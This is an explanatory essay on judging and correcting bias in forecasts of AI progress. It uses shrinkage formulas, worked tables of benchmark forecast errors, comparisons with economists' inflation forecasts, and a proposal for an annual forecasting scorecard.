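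Economic output can't yet provide a decisive test, because most forecasters expected little effect by now. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for the American economy that should eventually allow a better one. Productivity forecasts will reach their target dates sooner. METR's respondents expect AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027, and METR wants to survey them again. A second survey would show whether their expectations match their later impressions, but checking whether those impressions are accurate would take another trial, with developers willing to work without AI.

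## Deciding whether to correct new forecasts for past bias

Suppose a group has underestimated AI benchmark scores for years and now predicts a score of 60% on a new benchmark. Raising that forecast will help only if the cause of the old errors persists, the forecasters haven't already allowed for it, and the new question resembles the ones they got wrong.

Ajeya Cotra's record shows that correcting for past bias can backfire. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly too high, so a reader correcting for that would have lowered the next set, which was already too low. In January 2026 Cotra expected that by December the best AI system would complete half of the software tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra's guess had risen to over 100 hours, because METR had already measured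 one model at about 12 hours.

Cotra traced the error to a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which came from seven years of data. The best time horizon in January was about five hours, and the forecast for December depends heavily on which period is used to estimate the trend.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Implied time horizon, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
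| 2024 to 2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra concluded that the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. When a scorer knows the cause of an error, as here, it's better to fix the cause than to add a constant to every forecast. For example, replacing an outdated starting value improves the forecasts that relied on it and leaves the others unchanged.

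A bias on one kind of question may be absent from another. In Open Philanthropy's analysis of the Metaculus tournament, forecasters were too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power, so raising every forecast would have made the ones on computing power worse. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be poorly calibrated on long, vague ones. In August, although milestones were arriving early, Cotra saw no need to "mechanically" raise the probabilities of extreme outcomes, such as full automation of AI research. According to Planned Obsolescence, this was because the scored tasks weren't typical and people Cotra respects had called the original forecasts too bullish.

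### How much of an estimated bias to use

Even if all three conditions hold, the estimate of the bias contains noise, and applying it in full means applying the noise too. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which keeps only part of the estimate:

Correction = estimated bias × prior variance / (prior variance + standard error²)

The prior variance describes the typical size of such biases. If a scorer thinks, before looking at the record, that a group's bias is typically about 0.3 log-odds in either direction, the prior variance is 0.3² = 0.09. An imprecise estimate has a large standard error, so the formula keeps little of it.

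The AI Digest survey's average error on its four percentage benchmarks was +0.27 log-odds, with a standard error of 0.34. With a prior variance of 0.09, the scorer keeps 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.34²) = 44% of that estimate, a correction of +0.12 log-odds. The next table shows how other assumptions would change a forecast of 60%.

| Typical size of bias assumed | Share of estimate kept | Correction | 60% becomes |
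|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | +0.07 | 62% |
| 0.3 | 44% | +0.12 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 68% | +0.18 | 64% |
| No shrinkage | 100% | +0.27 | 66% |

None of these corrections would change many decisions, and the right correction is probably smaller still, because the standard error of 0.34 assumes that the four benchmarks are independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.76, and the second row's correction falls from +0.12 to +0.04.

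The formula also assumes that a bias is as likely to be negative as positive. Someone who had studied the 2022 misses might instead start by believing that forecasters are about 0.5 too low on benchmarks. Shrinking toward 0.5 instead of zero, with the same variance, gives a correction of +0.40. The starting belief therefore matters more than the four results, so a scorer should publish it.

### Trying a correction on other forecasts

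A correction will nearly always seem to work on the forecasts that produced it, so the fair test is to apply it to other forecasts. Suppose someone in late 2024 had raised every benchmark forecast by 0.5 log-odds, about the size of the MMLU error in Steinhardt's 2022 contest. The table applies that rule to the AI Digest survey, using medians and outcomes from Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Raised by 0.5 | Outcome | Error before | Error after |
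|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 88% | 92.4% | 80.9% | −0.55 | −1.05 |
| Cybench | 62% | 72.9% | 82% | +1.03 | +0.53 |
| OSWorld | 60% | 71.2% | 72.6% | +0.57 | +0.07 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 52.4% | 40.7% | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| Average, ignoring sign | | | | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The correction helped on Cybench and OSWorld but did nearly as much harm on the other two, where the forecasts were already high enough. In percentage points, the average error did fall, from 10.1 to 8.4, so the result depends somewhat on the scale. No correction that moved every forecast by the same distance could have done much better, because the errors were so spread out that the lowest possible average was 0.53 log-odds. A correction of +1.2, the average of the contest's MMLU and MATH errors, would have raised the average error to 0.93.

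The same correction would have helped on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions. It raises the public's forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 from 27% to 38%, close to the outcome of 40.7%. It also raises the median expert forecast that the Forecasting Research Institute published for LiveCodeBench Pro from 14% to 21%. But AI had reached 53% on that benchmark by the end of 2025, according to Todd, so the correction was about a quarter of the size it needed to be.

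Economists have tried this for longer, with much more data. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected US inflation forecasts every quarter since 1968, and early studies found them biased. *An Evaluation of Inflation Forecasts from Surveys Using Real-Time Data*, which Dean Croushore first issued in 2006, repeated those tests over a longer period and found no bias. Anyone who had adjusted the forecasts using results from the late 1970s and early 1980s would have substantially increased the errors. The published version, Croushore (2010), found several episodes in which forecasters kept making the same mistake, but each was nearly over by the time anyone could identify it.

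Croushore (2026), in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, tested bias correction again with better methods. For each quarter, Croushore estimated the average past error using only the data available at the time and added it to the new forecast. Some versions cut the typical error by 5% or more, but the improvement was never statistically significant. AI forecasting has only a few years of comparable records, so there is little reason to expect a correction to work better there unless the bias is much larger.

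Correcting for past bias may improve AI forecasts by more than 5%, at least for some groups on some questions. The AI errors in the 2022 tournament and the forecast of 2054 for a Millennium Prize-class problem were far too large for a 5% improvement to fix. But forecasters are also more likely to notice large errors, so they may already have adjusted for them.

### Forecasters who have already adjusted

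Todd attributes forecasts that were too low to thinking in percentage points and expecting progress to fall back to its old pace. Todd reports having corrected both habits by the end of 2025 and says that later forecasts were more accurate. This is Todd's own assessment, written in October 2026 while the end-of-year questions were still open, but it is plausible.

Correcting such a forecaster's numbers a second time can introduce a large error. The AI Digest respondents' revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Multiplying Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 by 1.9 would give about $430 billion, nearly twice what revenue would reach if it kept growing at the rate of the first seven months.

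Steinhardt's own forecasts provide a cleaner case, because the 2023 MATH score was slightly below the median Steinhardt published after the 2022 misses. Adding the previous year's MATH error of 1.94 log-odds would have raised that median to at least 94%, making the forecast less accurate.

Hypermind's forecasters saw the same results but learned less from them, and were again too low on MMLU, according to *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. One participant in the 2022 tournament cited the contest's MATH result as "a warning to not underestimate future progress", yet both groups' final forecasts for MATH were still too low. Knowing about a bias apparently doesn't always remove it, so a scorer has to check whether each group is still biased.

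The easiest way to check whether forecasters have already corrected for their past bias is to compare their new forecast with a simple continuation of the trend. If a group's old forecasts assumed that progress would slow and its new one assumes that the current pace will hold, the group has probably made the correction itself. Asking forecasters for their reasons also helps. Steinhardt published a list of expected sources of improvement along with the numbers, and could later see that the list had left out one of the main sources, the additional data used to train bigger models.

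### Correcting just as the trend changes

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 1.0 log-odds a year for three years while forecasters expect 0.5. Their error is +0.5 every year, which looks like a dependable bias. In the fourth year, progress slows to 0.4. The uncorrected forecast of 0.5 has an error of −0.1, while the forecast corrected by adding 0.5 has an error of −0.6. If the forecasters have also learned from their past errors and now expect 1.0, the corrected forecast is 1.5 and its error is −1.1.

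After o3's big jump on FrontierMath, the Epoch AI reviewer expected the top score at the end of 2025 to be clearly above 50%, and thought 75% wasn't unreasonable. It was 40.7%, which the reviewer blames partly on having updated too much on one release. But lowering the next year's forecast to correct for that miss would also have been a mistake, because the score reached 94% a year later.

People can also correct for a bias that nobody has measured. In 2021, Eli Lifland chose a late date for general AI to offset the early dates common in AI safety. By July 2022, Lifland had decided that forecasters, including Lifland, had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU, and moved the date ten years earlier, according to the AI Futures Project.

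Forecasters can't reliably know in advance that a trend is about to change, so widening the range is often a better response to a bad record than shifting the median. If past errors were typically 0.6 log-odds, a forecaster can widen the range to match without deciding which way the next error will go.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also affect what happens, which complicates both scoring and correction. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The semiconductor industry planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because any firm that failed to keep up with the predicted pace would fall behind its rivals. Optimistic AI forecasts could similarly speed up progress by attracting money and researchers, and pessimistic ones could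 slow it by discouraging investment and research.

Some forecasters hope to slow the progress they predict. Lifland and colleagues forecast in November 2026 that AI able to replace a company's best researchers would probably arrive in 2027, and in the same post urged the industry to pause or slow down. Their forecast assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if companies do pause and the milestone doesn't arrive, a scorer should record that the forecast's condition failed, not that it overestimated progress.

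Setting such forecasts aside means someone has to decide whether a delay of a few weeks counts as "substantial". The organiser should define this in advance and also ask for the probability of a slowdown, which can be scored whatever happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because the answers can show decision-makers what difference a choice would make. Forecasters may be worse at conditional questions, though. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the remaining challenges for AI systems that already equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions.

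Forecasts probably have a negligible influence on the outcomes of most questions. For example, 421 survey answers are very unlikely to have changed anyone's OSWorld score. A chief executive's public target is more likely to affect the outcome, so scorers should avoid using such forecasts to estimate anyone else's bias.

### A standing scorecard

Nearly all the difficulties above come from scoring forecasts that other people collected for other purposes. An organisation that wanted to measure bias properly could run the same exercise every year:

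1. Publish the questions, the rule for choosing them, the starting values, the baselines and the resolution rules before anyone answers. Without a fixed rule, the selection can decide the result, which is partly why people look too optimistic on the AI Forecast Ledger and too cautious in Todd's review.
2. Ask only about events whose outcome nobody can know yet. ForecastBench already does this with 1,000 questions that it renews regularly, as *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) explains.
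3. Put the questions to researchers, company staff, superforecasters and the public in the same two weeks. Add an AI forecaster, which is now cheap, but collect its answers before publishing anyone else's so that it can't copy them.
4. Ask for a median, an 80% range and a sentence or two of reasoning. Repeat some questions with the same people each year.
5. Include benchmarks, dated milestones, revenue, measured productivity and public opinion, and report the signed error for each separately.
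6. Score on fixed dates, after the deadlines, to avoid the one-sided results of early scoring. Decide beforehand which version of the outcome counts. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, then at about 12 after fixing a bug. Croushore faces the same choice with inflation data, which the government goes on revising for years. Scoring against both the first figure and the latest one shows whether it matters.
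7. Publish the individual answers and the code, so that anyone can regrade a question or try another way of combining forecasts.
8. Calculate next year's correction from earlier years only, with shrinkage, and score the corrected and uncorrected forecasts side by side. Use the correction in planning only after it has won for several years.

The last step will take years. If the true bias on benchmarks is 0.27 log-odds and errors vary as much as they did in the AI Digest survey, a scorer needs about 25 independent benchmark questions to detect it. If the scorecard has 12 benchmark questions a year and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, each year is equivalent to about 2.8 independent questions, and detection takes nine years. Asking 100 questions a year would only cut that to about eight. A bias twice as large would take two or three years to detect.

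Small differences between groups can be just as hard to pin down. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question. Scores varied so much between questions that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. A year earlier, the gap had been 20 points, which was statistically significant. Metaculus could detect this change only because it repeats the comparison every season.

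The AI Digest survey is the closest thing to such a scorecard for AI progress. According to the AI Futures Project, the survey ran again in January 2026, so the 2026 results will soon allow a first test of a correction estimated from the 2025 answers.
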